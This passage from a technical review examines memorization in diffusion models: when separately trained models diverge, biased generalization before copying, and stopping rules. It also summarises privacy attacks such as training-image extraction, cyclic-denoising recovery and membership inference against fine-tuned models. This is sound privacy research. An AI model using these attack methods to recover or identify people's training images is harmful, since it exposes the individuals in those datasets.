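A comparison also has to account for the fresh noise that many samplers add at every step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) show in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* that this added noise matters more than the starting noise. Using the models that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had trained on 100,000 faces, they found an average similarity of 0.91 when both samplers added the same noise and 0.02 when the added noise differed. With the same added noise but different starting noise, the similarity was still 0.89. If a comparison matched only the starting noise, the sampler's randomness could therefore look like a difference between models. Both face studies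 described next fixed the starting noise and the added noise.

Emmerling and colleagues also found that two models trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each agreed closely after 50 passes. So a small training set does not by itself make two models disagree, and one has to compare them throughout training to see when they start to disagree.

### Faces that match until copying begins

Favero and colleagues were the first to do so. They trained two U-Nets with a base width of 128 channels, each on a different set of 2,048 CelebA faces, and compared their images at checkpoints over 262,144 steps. The two models generated nearly identical images up to τ_mem. After that, their images grew steadily less alike, and each model's images became more similar to its own training set. Some of the early faces were malformed in the same way in both models, so the flaws did not come from either training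 set.

Their two models trained on separate sets of grammar strings followed the same pattern. To measure it, the researchers compared the probabilities p and q that the models gave to the possible symbols at each position, using the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no symbol in common. For two possible symbols, predictions of 50:50 and 60:40 are 0.07 apart. The distance between the models stayed stable for most of training and jumped when they began to copy. Favero and colleagues conclude that stopping early gives a model that is nearly independent of the particular examples it trained on.

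### Faces that part while the test loss is still falling

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues reported in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (March 2026) that the models diverge earlier than this. They used the code, small greyscale face images and network width from the face experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, but trained with Adam. They trained 15 models, each on a different set of 1,024 faces, for 5,000 passes and averaged their results over the 105 pairs. At each checkpoint they generated 512 images per model.

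The average distance between paired images fell, reached a minimum and rose again. The test loss also fell and rose, but its minimum came much later. With batches of 512, each pass takes two steps, so the checkpoints they illustrate correspond to these steps:

| Passes | Steps | Images from a typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 222 | Noisy, but already similar |
| 213 | 426 | Clearer and more similar |
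| 620 | 1,240 | Nearly identical; distance near its minimum |
| 1,333 | 2,666 | Some visibly different; test loss near its minimum |

More than half of the training up to the lowest test loss therefore took place after the models had begun to diverge. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this period biased generalization. The model still gets better at removing noise from new faces, but its output depends more and more on the faces in its training set. The standard copy test barely detected this, with an average copy fraction below 0.001 even at the checkpoint where it was highest.

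Two models could also make different predictions for reasons unrelated to their training examples, such as different random starting weights. Garnier-Brun and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment. They added the same noise to 1,000 faces from model A's training set, gave the noisy images to both models and measured the distance between their predictions. They did the same with 1,000 faces that neither model had trained on. Random differences between the two training runs should affect both groups of faces equally.

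Early in training, the distance between the two models' predictions was the same for both groups. Once the models began to diverge, this distance differed between the groups, and the gap was clear at the lowest test loss. The gap was largest at low and moderate noise, where most of the image signal remains, and smaller when noise hid more of the face. This is better evidence of a bias towards the training data than the generated images alone.

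### Checks against an exact answer

For faces, nobody knows what an unbiased model would generate. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore used strings of 16 symbols, generated from a tree of rules much like the artificial grammar but with some rules more common than others. With six symbols and four rules for each, there are about 6 billion possible strings. An algorithm called belief propagation computes the best possible prediction for any noisy string, so the researchers could measure how far a trained network's predictions were from the best possible ones. They first reported the bias in this kind of data in *Early-stopping Too Late?*, presented at a workshop in July 2025.

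They began with pairs of transformers trained on separate sets of strings. As with the models trained on faces, the two networks' predictions began to diverge while both were still getting closer to the exact answer.

Next they measured how close generated strings came to the training set. For each of 50,000 generated strings, they found the training string that matched it at the most positions. They repeated this for 50,000 new strings from the grammar to get the distribution of matches expected by chance. With 12,000 training strings, the two distributions were most alike well before the test loss reached its minimum. Later in training, the generated strings were too close to the training set, although they were not copies. Single runs with Adam fluctuated a lot, so they averaged 15 runs to get a clear curve.

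For the third check, Garnier-Brun and colleagues added noise to a clean string, up to a chosen level, and had the model remove it step by step. They did this about 100,000 times at each noise level and recorded how many of the original symbols the model restored. They then divided the result by the exact algorithm's score on the same task, because some strings are easier to restore than others.

At the checkpoint where generated strings were at their most natural distance from the training set, the model restored training strings and unseen strings equally well. At the checkpoint with the lowest test loss, it restored training strings clearly better than unseen ones. Its score on unseen strings had also moved closer to the exact algorithm's, so a developer who checked only unseen strings would see a better model.

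### How a model can improve and become biased at once

The loss itself shows how the two can go together. The researchers train the network by penalising it for giving a low probability to the correct symbol. If x₀ is the clean string, x̂ the exact prediction from the noisy version and x̂_θ the network's prediction, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\ell = \underbrace{-\,\hat x\cdot\log \hat x_\theta}_{\text{imitation}}\;\underbrace{-\,(x_0-\hat x)\cdot\log \hat x_\theta}_{\text{data-dependent}} .$$

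The first term measures how closely the network matches the exact prediction. The second depends on which clean string the noisy input came from. It averages to zero on new data, because the exact prediction is by definition the average of all the clean strings that could have produced the input. It need not do so on the training set, where a network can lower it by shifting its predictions towards the training strings.

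Take a position where only two symbols are possible. The exact prediction gives 70 per cent to the symbol that the training string really has:

| Network's probability for that symbol | Imitation term | Data-dependent term | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | −0.66 | 0.11 |

On average, the test loss for this noisy input equals the imitation term. A network that raises the probability it gives the training string's symbol from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers its test loss from 0.69 to 0.64, even though 0.8 is too high. If the probability rises further, to 0.9, the test loss is higher than it was at 0.5. In the trained networks, Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that the data-dependent term on training strings began to fall markedly during the biased phase, while the imitation term was still falling.

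The proposed explanation for the timing builds on the order of learning seen in the artificial grammar, where simple patterns come before complex ones. Two networks learn the same rules at every level that their training strings can determine. At the next level, each network learns an approximation from its own strings. These approximations differ between the two networks, but they still help with new strings because the training strings follow the real rules.

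To test this, the researchers made simplified versions of the exact algorithm that ignore the top levels of the tree, and checked which version each network came closest to:

| Training strings (n) | Levels in the best-matching version, out of four | Biased phase |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | Wider |
| 12,000 | 3 | Clear |
| 70,000 | 4 | Negligible |

In every case, the bias set in after the network had come closest to its best-matching version. With more data, the network learns more levels properly and has less to approximate from individual strings. Garnier-Brun and colleagues note that the steps between levels are gradual, especially with Adam, so the bias has no sharp onset.

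This account fits what Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan saw in image networks. As the training sets grew from 300 to 30,000 images, networks trained on separate sets agreed more on broad patterns, but their agreement on finer patterns stayed the same or got worse. If photographs contain detail at every scale, any training set may be too small to capture some of it, so a biased phase might never vanish completely. But the three sizes in the table are for strings, and the face experiment used only n = 1,024, so nobody has yet shown how the onset of bias on faces changes with n.

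### The same bias without a neural network

Neural networks and gradient descent are not needed to produce the effect. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also defined a simple generator that picks a training string at random and changes some of its symbols. At each position, the original symbol has weight 1 and each of the five others has weight e^(−ε), so the chance of keeping the original is

$$\frac{1}{1+5e^{-\varepsilon}} .$$

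At ε = 0 the output is completely random. At ε = 3 the generator keeps each symbol with probability 0.80, or about 13 of the 16 on average, and for very large ε it only copies.

The researchers calculated the test loss for each value of ε, using the exact score of this generator. At the value with the lowest test loss, the generated strings were already much closer to the training set than new strings from the grammar would be. When data are scarce, placing extra probability around known examples is a reasonable way to predict new ones, and it lowers the test loss. However, this generator does not encode the grammar's rules, so its output depends on individual training strings far more than a network's needs to. The result shows that samples can be biased at the lowest test loss, but not how large the bias is in a trained model.

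Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, solved a similar problem for continuous data. They place a Gaussian bump of width h on each of n training points in d dimensions and ask which width gives the best estimate of the true density. Below a critical width, a few nearby training points determine the estimate at a typical new point. If D is the distance to the nearest training point divided by √d, the logarithm of the estimated density per dimension is then, up to a constant,

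$$-\log h - \frac{D^2}{2h^2},$$

which is largest at h = D. With 164 points in 51 dimensions and unit variance, the critical width is about 1.37, while their formulas put D at about 1.04. The best width is therefore well inside the range where the estimate depends strongly on individual examples, and the authors prove this kind of result for large n and d rather than for one small simulation.

### How far the two studies conflict

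Favero and colleagues seem to say that models stay independent of their training examples until copying begins, while Garnier-Brun and colleagues seem to say that they don't. Much of the difference arises because the two groups measured different things.

One reason for the difference is that the studies use different reference points. In most of their experiments, Favero and colleagues place τ_mem where the training and test losses split. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compare the onset of bias with the minimum of the test loss, which comes after the split if the training loss starts to fall faster than the test loss while both are still decreasing. The data-dependent term produces this kind of gap because the network can lower it on training data but not on new data. Two models could therefore agree until the losses split and diverge before the test loss reaches its minimum, as both studies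 report. Confirming this for faces would require plotting both losses and the distance between models for the same runs.

The measurements also differ in sensitivity. Favero and colleagues followed one pair of face models, so a small early rise in distance would be hard to tell from chance. Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw large differences between runs, but the early minimum stands out in their average over 105 pairs. For the strings, they chose the noise level at which imperfect models differ most from the exact answer. For the grammar, Favero and colleagues averaged over whole noising trajectories, which could hide a difference confined to a narrow range of noise.

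The two groups' results may still partly disagree. The distance between the grammar models stayed stable until it jumped. The rules in that grammar are all equally common, whereas Garnier-Brun and colleagues used rules that were not, and the two groups also used different networks. Either difference could make the change more gradual, but neither group has tested this.

A very sensitive comparison can also reveal differences unrelated to copying. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained two models on separate sets of 100,000 faces. The models produced similar images from heavy noise, but at a noise level of σ = 0.001, the similarity between the directions in which they moved an image was only 0.55. Yet a model trained on 100,000 faces removed noise about equally well from training and test images. At such low noise, the models were inaccurate and often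 moved an image further from the clean original. Disagreement between two models is therefore a sign of bias only if the models also treat their own training images differently from other images. For this reason, the second face experiment and the noise-and-restore test provide stronger evidence than the distance between outputs.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained pairs of networks on different sets of faces for 50,000 steps each. Networks trained on up to 1,000 images largely reproduced them. With 3,000 or more, the two networks still generated different images, even though each network's images were about as close to the other's training set as to its own. This comparison averages over whole images, so it could miss a weak bias towards particular details, but it suggests that any bias was small.

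The two studies probably agree about exact copies and differ about how early a weaker dependence on the training set starts. Stopping before copying begins prevents exact copies, but at n = 1,024 the weaker dependence may still be present.

### Larger models and open questions

Some evidence suggests that larger models lean towards their training images in a similar way. Kaiser and Kollmann had EDM2 models trained on ImageNet predict the finished image from intermediate points on their sampling paths. Using DINOv2 features, they compared each prediction with its 20 nearest training images and its 20 nearest held-out images of the same class. With longer training and larger networks, the predictions leaned more towards the training images, but their similarity to held-out images did not fall. The face models likewise became more biased without getting worse on new data. Kaiser and Kollmann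 say it is still an open question how this lean relates to copying or privacy leaks.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They studied only standard diffusion models of moderate size, on small images and short strings, and their distance measures can't detect copying of meaning or style. They offer no method for preventing the bias. They suspect that guidance could amplify it by steering samples towards details learned from particular examples, but they did not test this. They also did not extract any training image from a model in the biased phase, and they leave the connection between bias and extraction to future work.

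## Attacks on trained models and what they say about privacy

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found models that hardly ever copied a face but still treated their training faces differently from other faces. How much this matters to the people in the photographs depends on what an outsider can get out of such a model. An outsider might be able to make it regenerate a whole training image, or part of one, such as a half that someone has cropped out. They might also be able to tell whether a particular image was in the training set, which would reveal a diagnosis if the set came from a cancer clinic.

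A measured copy fraction of zero puts an upper bound on how often ordinary sampling produces whole copies. This bound applies only to the prompts and sampling method used in the test. An outsider may still be able to identify which images were in the training set or recover parts of them.

### Training images recovered from finished models

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion, which had 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 pictures for each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. They took ten near-identical pictures for one caption as a sign of a stored image, because a model that composes something new gives a different picture for each random starting point. They confirmed 94 recovered images by pixel distance and found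 13 more by eye. Most were photographs of a recognisable person, and about a third carried a copyright notice that restricts reuse.

An ordinary copy fraction would probably not have detected this copying. Only about one in 3,700 of the captions tested produced a confirmed copy, even though they belonged to the images most likely to be copied. Imagen, a larger Google model that had trained for longer on less data, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images tested.

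For CIFAR-10, they trained 16 models on random halves of the collection and generated about a million images. Among these they found copies of 1,280 different training images, 2.5 per cent of the collection. Two models released by other groups produced copies of 232 and 301 training images in a million samples each. If each of those copies appeared only once in the million, a test of 10,000 samples would contain two or three copies on average, and none between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. A model can therefore pass a test of that size by luck, even though a longer search would recover hundreds of training images.

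### An image that occurs many times

These results come from finished models, so they don't show when copying began. They do show that it is very uneven.

An image that occurs k times has weight k/n in the training loss instead of 1/n. In the kernel argument, the speed at which a model learns the pull towards an example is proportional to this weight. The bound on the onset then becomes

$$\tau_{\text{mem}}(k) \gtrsim \frac{n}{k\,\sigma^{\nu}},$$

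which suggests that copying of this image begins about k times earlier. This is an inference from the theory, not a measurement. For 32,768 faces, the figure of 300 steps per image puts the average onset at 9.8 million steps. A face that occurred 100 times would have an onset of about 98,000 steps, which is roughly when the samples become good. It would have no safe window, although the training set as a whole has a very long one.

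The evidence is consistent with the direction of this effect. Nasr and colleagues recovered images from Stable Diffusion most often when the images occurred at least 100 times in the training data, though they searched only among duplicates. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of recovered images fell from 1,280 to 986, so most of the copying did not depend on the duplicates they removed.

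They also planted images of random noise in a training set, repeating them different numbers of times, and measured how clearly they stood out in the finished model's loss. Some images inserted only twice reached the highest possible score, and the score did not rise steadily with the number of repeats. These results show that a little repetition can matter a lot, but they don't show how the onset of copying depends on k. A direct test would plant ordinary images 1, 10 and 100 times and record the step at which the model first reproduces each.

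Such a test could not use the standard distance ratio, which misses copies of duplicated images and so overlooks the ones most at risk.

### Are typical images or outliers more exposed?

Even after duplicates are removed, some training examples are at greater risk of being copied than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports an experiment with 20,000 distinct strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were much more common than others. At each checkpoint, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings had appeared for the first time. Strings made of common parts appeared earlier, on average, than strings made of rare ones. The grammar allows about 6 billion strings, so chance matches can't explain this.

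They found the same order for faces. They used CelebA's labels for 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how common each face's combination of attributes was. A model trained on 10,000 faces reproduced the faces with common combinations first. This may be because a typical example shares its parts with many others, so the model learns those parts early and has less left to learn before it can reproduce the whole.

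Other evidence suggests that unusual images are more exposed. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared models trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that the images furthest from their neighbours were copied most. As n grew, copying disappeared first where images were densely packed. Their theory explains this through the expected number of training images within a fixed distance of a point x,

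$$n\,p(x),$$

where p(x) is the probability that a random image falls within that distance. If a region holds a thousandth of the probability, a set of 50,000 images puts about 50 there, and a model can interpolate between them. If it holds a millionth, the expected number is 0.05, so an image that does fall there is usually alone, and the model's output in that region collapses onto it.

Results for large models are mixed. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training set and recovered three, none of which had a duplicate. The same approach recovered none of the 10,000 unusual images they tried with Stable Diffusion.

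Some of the conflict comes from the distance ratio. An isolated image is far from its nearest neighbour in the training set, so the test counts even a rough copy of it as copying, but not an equally rough copy of a typical image. This could exaggerate the copying of isolated images in CIFAR-10. The result for typical faces used the same ratio, but the bias works against that result. The bias does not affect the result for strings, because the researchers counted only exact matches.

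The studies also measure different things. One records when an image first appears, and the other measures how strongly a model trained on a given number of images copies it. A model may have stored an unusual image and still seldom generate it, because few sampling paths lead to it. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem with a test that starts from the image itself, and found that the training images easiest to identify looked very unlike the rest of CIFAR-10. So typical images may be the first to appear in a model's output, while unusual ones are the easiest to identify as training data. None of these experiments measures both over the same training run, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

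Early stopping may also come too late to protect some unusual images. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in image classifiers, the exposure of the hardest examples is largely determined early in training. Diffusion models may behave differently.

### Recovering images before any copies appear

Ordinary sampling starts from pure noise and may never come near a stored image. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a more sensitive measurement, which repeatedly adds some noise to pictures, uses the model to remove it, and records where the pictures settle. If the model has stored a training image, nearby pictures drift towards it and stay there. The method recovered training images from single finished models without captions or access to the training set.

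Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, applied the same measurement at several points during training. They started from ordinary generated images and classed the results with the usual distance ratio:

| Training set | Training steps | Copies in ordinary samples | Copies after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 faces | 5,200 | 0% | 0% |
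| 4,096 faces | 10,000 | 0% | 9.8% |
| 4,096 faces | 20,000 | 0.13% | 21% |
| 8,192 CIFAR-10 images | 49,500 | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 CIFAR-10 images | 83,000 | 0% | 3.2% |

A copy fraction of zero therefore does not show that a model has stored no training images. Stopping before the losses split did protect the training images against this measurement. Verma and colleagues chose the earliest checkpoint in each run for its image quality before overfitting, and the measurement recovered nothing from those checkpoints. It did recover training images from the checkpoints at 10,000 and 83,000 steps, which come after overfitting had begun but before ordinary samples contained copies.

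The percentages count how many pictures ended on a training image, not how many different training images they reached, so many pictures may have ended on the same few. Pictures can also settle without copying a training image. At the earliest CIFAR-10 checkpoint, about half the pictures settled on stripes, blocks of colour or other patterns that matched no training image.

Verma and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain why isolated images are vulnerable. Suppose a model has learned the empirical score exactly, and each round adds noise of variance q. The probability that a round starting at training image i returns to it is at least

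$$1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-d_{ij}^2/8q},$$

where d_ij is the distance between images i and j. With 4,096 images and q = 1, this gives at least 99 per cent if all the others are at distance 10, but only 31 per cent if they are at distance 8. The result describes a model that has finished copying its training set, so it does not predict when an image becomes recoverable.

### Telling whether an image was in the training set

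A membership inference attack estimates whether a model trained on a particular example. The simplest signal is the denoising error, which tends to be lower for training images. Once overfitting begins, this error reveals some information about membership. Copies appear only later, so a copy fraction of zero doesn't rule out this privacy leak.

Researchers usually report an attack's detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms, which is the share of training images it identifies when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen images. Random guessing would give a detection rate of 1 per cent.

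Stopping training when image quality is best does not prevent an attacker from detecting training images. Nasr and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models at their lowest FID, which averaged 3.5. They compared each image's error under the attacked model with its error under other models, some trained on that image and some not. The detection rate was 71 per cent. During training, it rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as FID improved. The signal was clearest at moderate noise, where Kaiser and Kollmann also found the largest gap between training and held-out error. Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, warn that a model can overfit badly at some noise levels while its average error across all levels looks normal.

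Some images are easier to denoise than others, whether or not the model has seen them. An unseen picture of a clear sky can have a lower error than a training picture of a crowd. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (Joseph and Hoshen, 2026) corrects for this by comparing an image's error at one noise level with its errors at a lower and a higher level. Suppose the unseen sky has an error of 0.02 at all three levels, while the training crowd has errors of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.06. Judged by raw error at the middle level, the sky would be mistaken for the training image, but only the crowd's error dips there, which is the sign of training. Across four models, this correction increased the separation between training and unseen images from 0.9 to 1.9 standard deviations.

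They tested the same kind of model at two points in training:

| Dataset | Training images | Detected after about 2,000 passes | Detected after about 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 21% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 18% | 57% |
| STL-10 | 50,000 | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

Halving the training time reduced detection by a factor of about three or four. The models trained on the larger sets leaked much less, even though all four models were trained for the same number of steps per image, about 16 at half the training time and 32 at the full time. But the two larger sets contain different kinds of pictures, so their size may not be the reason.

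Verma and colleagues tracked membership inference more closely through training. They measured whether the score around an image, at very low noise, points towards the image, as it does around a stored example. In a run on 1,024 faces, the test loss was lowest at 45,000 steps. Training faces began to differ from held-out faces at 65,000 steps, and the first copies appeared at 90,000. More than 1 per cent of samples were copies at 155,000 steps, close to the 154,000 given by Bonnaire and colleagues' width formula for such a network. When Verma and colleagues varied the training set size n from 512 to 2,048, the training faces began to differ at a step proportional to n. More data therefore seems to delay this signal as well as copying.

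When they used the measure as an attack on face models, the detection rate rose steeply:

| Training steps | Training faces detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 3.5% |
| 115,000 | 32% |
| 200,000 | 99.5% |

They state that the attack works well before copies appear, but they don't give n for these figures. If n was 1,024, the attack was barely better than guessing at 60,000 steps, and copies had already appeared by 115,000. On data drawn from two Gaussian clouds, detection was near chance at 42,000 steps and reached 49 per cent at 97,000, when 4.3 per cent of the outputs from a model trained on 512 examples were already copies. These checkpoints are too far apart to show a long period in which detection is reliable and the model produces no copies.

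This is moderately reassuring for someone who stops training at the lowest test loss. But it concerns only one measure. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found a bias before the test loss reached its lowest point, which shows that a more sensitive comparison can still separate training faces from other faces at that point.

### Fine-tuned models and collections of images

The original version of a fine-tuned model is often public, so an attacker can compare the two. Joseph and Hoshen fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 416, 2,500 and 10,000 images, each for about 20 steps per image, and measured how much the error on each image had fallen relative to the original model. Without using captions, they detected between 97 and nearly 100 per cent of the training images at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An image that was hard for the original model is usually hard for the fine-tuned one too, so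 the difference in error is almost entirely due to fine-tuning.

These measurements require access to the model's predictions during denoising, which a commercial service may not offer. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only finished images. At the highest noise level in Stable Diffusion's training, about 7 per cent of the original signal remains, and a fine-tuned model learns to use this trace. If the starting noise carries a trace of an image, the output is therefore closer to that image when the model was trained on it. The attack identified 22 per cent of training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen ones. It works only if the service lets users choose the starting noise, but it does not need the model's internal predictions, so hiding them reduces the risk without removing it.

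A signal that is weak for one image can be strong for a collection. At the detection rate of 3.3 per cent for STL-10 after 2,000 passes, an artist who tests 1,000 pictures would expect about 33 flags if the model had trained on them and 10 if it had not. If the flags are independent, a model that had not trained on the pictures would produce 33 or more less than once in ten million times. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of pooled test to show that a suspect model derives from a particular developer's model. With the same statistics, artists can check whether a developer used their work, but outsiders can also check whether a model trained on a hospital's records.

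### Leaking part of an example

Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had models fill in the missing half. The best reconstructions were much closer to the originals when the model had trained on those images. Someone who has part of a picture can therefore learn more from a model than ordinary sampling would reveal. A copy fraction does not measure this, because ordinary samples don't start from half of a real picture.

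A model can also reproduce fragments in ordinary samples. In the artificial grammar, the difficulty is that a fair model will generate some of the training fragments by chance. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* corrects for this with

$$\lambda = \frac{c-f}{1-f},$$

where f is the share of all valid fragments that occur in the training set and c is the share of generated valid fragments that do. If the training set contains 20 per cent of the valid fragments and 60 per cent of the generated ones match it, λ is 0.5, as if the model copied half of its fragments and invented the rest fairly. This is the measure behind the earlier finding that models copy fragments before whole strings.

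Not every copied fragment exposes someone. The model copied the most common fragments first, and a fragment that many examples share reveals little about any one of them. A rare fragment, such as a distinctive scar, would reveal more. The early effect may damage variety more than privacy. Both the grammar and face models produced too many common features for a time before they copied whole examples. In the grammar models, the test loss generally rose before this happened, so stopping at the rise avoided it. However, a developer who saved checkpoints too rarely could easily miss the right moment.

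### The guarantee that early stopping lacks

All the protection described so far depends on the attacks that researchers have tried. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can achieve. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta .$$

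The parameter ε limits how much one example can change the probability of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. It follows that

$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-alarm rate}+\delta .$$

With differential privacy and negligible δ, a membership inference attack with a 1 per cent false alarm rate can detect at most 2.7 per cent of training examples if ε is 1, or about 20 per cent if ε is 3. At ε = 50 the bound is useless. The guarantee covers both typical and unusual examples, and it holds against future attacks as well as known ones. Repetition weakens it because ε grows in proportion to the number of times an example occurs, so an image that occurs three times under ε = 1 has the protection of ε = 3. Differential privacy also does not hide what many examples have in common, such as the style of an artist with hundreds of pictures in the training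 set.

The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total at every step. Early stopping does neither, so a single unusual image can still have a large effect on the model before training ends. The two methods can work together because the privacy loss of DP-SGD accumulates with every step, so a shorter run needs less noise for the same ε.

Image quality is the obstacle to using DP-SGD. When Nasr and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, training failed even at ε of about 50, and a useful amount of either gradient clipping or noise alone was enough to cause the failure. They noted that others had trained small diffusion models this way without much loss of quality. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues still described the damage to quality as substantial and the extra computation as significant, though they were proposing a rival defence. Developers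 who need a privacy guarantee for every person in a training set therefore still have to accept worse images or a simpler task, even if they stop training early.

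## Stopping rules compared

Early stopping gives no formal guarantee, but it costs far less image quality than differential privacy. A developer who relies on it still has to decide when to stop, and there are five obvious rules:

| Stop when | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss is lowest | Held-out examples | Fewer examples to train on | A weak bias towards the training set | Copies, and most of the membership signal |
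| FID is best | Thousands of samples per checkpoint | Generating them | Copying | Poor images only |
| Copies are about to appear | Thousands of samples per checkpoint | Generating them and searching the training set | Rare copies, fragments, membership | Whole copies in ordinary output |
| Two models begin to diverge | Models trained on separate halves of the data | Twice the training, half the data each | Mistakes that both models make | Dependence on individual examples |
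| A step budget runs out | Small pilot runs | Roughly a tenth of the main run | Repeated images, a wrong exponent | Whichever harm the pilots measured |

### Test loss, FID and paired models

Of the stopping signals, test loss takes the least compute to track because it requires no sampling. Favero and colleagues measured it on 1,024 held-out CIFAR-10 images. Held-out images can't be used for training, however, and holding out a tenth of a small collection makes copying begin about a tenth sooner. A developer can recognise the minimum only after training past it, so checkpoints have to be saved along the way. Stopping at the minimum prevents copies, although a model can already be biased towards its training images by then. It does not ensure the best images. Marion and Wu note that test loss correlates poorly with visual quality, which is why developers prefer FID.

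Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID can mean choosing one that copies training images. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs with 2,000 images, Wang, Wang and Cai looked for the lowest FID under a limit on the share of samples that were copies. The lowest FID was 75.6 with a limit of 5 per cent and 73.9 with a limit of 10 per cent. At the second checkpoint, about 7 per cent of the samples were copies. Favero and colleagues, however, found the lowest FID at the onset of overfitting, when there were no copies. The results can differ because FID falls as long as the gain in image quality outweighs the loss of variety, and that balance differs between set-ups.

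Comparing paired models can reveal a bias that the copy test misses, but it requires splitting the training set in half. With 100,000 images, each model trains on 50,000, so it copies sooner and produces somewhat worse images than a model trained on the full set. The developer then has to release one of these weaker models, or retrain on all the images and guess how much later the bias sets in. The distance measured from a single pair is also noisy. Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw a clear minimum in this distance only after averaging over 105 pairs.

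### Certifying a low copy rate

Counting copies looks like the most direct rule, but a developer who tests many checkpoints and keeps the best one will often keep a lucky one. Wang, Wang and Cai measured how often this happens. They allowed at most 5 per cent copies, took up to 100 checkpoints from each of five training runs, and tested with 5,000 fresh samples per checkpoint. They repeated the selection 100 times per run:

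| Way of choosing the checkpoint | Test samples | Released a model over the limit | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest FID among those measured under 5% | 500,000 | 459 of 500 times | 74.0 |
| Pick one well under the limit, then test only that one | 5,000 | Never | 77.9 |
| Test in a fixed order and stop at the first failure | 153,000 | Never | 77.9 |
| Test all, with a stricter threshold for each | 500,000 | Once | 75.6 |

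The simple rule failed 92 per cent of the time, but narrowly, with an average of 5.15 per cent copies. FID kept improving as copying increased, so the best passing checkpoint was nearly always right at the limit.

The stricter threshold allows for the number of checkpoints tested. If N samples from a checkpoint contain no copies, and the developer accepts a probability δ of being wrong anywhere among M checkpoints, the true copy rate could still be as high as

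$$U = 1-\left(\frac{\delta}{M}\right)^{1/N}.$$

With 5,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the lowest copying rate that can be certified is 0.06 per cent for a single checkpoint and 0.15 per cent for the best of 100. No number of samples can certify a rate of zero. A limit of 5 per cent is very lenient for private photographs. The certificate covers only the copy test and the prompts that the developer used.

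### A step budget from small pilot runs

A budget avoids repeated testing during the main run. The developer finds the onset on a small subset and scales it up:

$$\tau_{\text{budget}} = \tau_{\text{pilot}}\left(\frac{n}{n_{\text{pilot}}}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{B_{\text{pilot}}}{B}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here β is the exponent of the growth with n, B is the batch size, and α is 0 if the number of steps determines the onset and 1 if the number of passes does.

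Suppose that a pilot with 1,000 images and batches of 128 starts to copy after 20,000 steps, and that the main run will use 100,000 images. If the onset is exactly proportional to n, it comes at 2 million steps. If the true exponent is 0.9, it comes at 63 times the pilot onset instead of 100 times, and a run of 2 million steps continues for 740,000 steps after copying has begun. Other exponents from the experiments give very different answers:

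| Exponent | Where it was seen | Multiple of the pilot onset | Onset in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Adam, random-feature model | 20 | 400,000 |
| 0.77 | Muon, CIFAR-10 | 35 | 690,000 |
| 0.9 | Illustration | 63 | 1.26 million |
| 1 | Proportional law | 100 | 2 million |
| 1.14 | Transformers on binary images | 191 | 3.8 million |

Extrapolation calls for caution with Adam, which most developers use. Wang, Wang and Cai measured exponents of 0.65 and 0.70 for Adam at two noise levels, in the same random-feature model where ordinary gradient descent gave values close to 1. Favero and colleagues found an exponent close to 1 with Adam in real image and text models, which is better evidence for practice, but a hundredfold extrapolation goes well beyond the range of those experiments.

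Favero and colleagues ran the only test of such a forecast on images, and the forecast was off by 12 per cent over an eightfold increase in n. The same error in the exponent would put a forecast off by about 28 per cent over a hundredfold increase. Stopping at half the proportional budget leaves a larger margin, since it is safe over that range for any exponent above 0.85.

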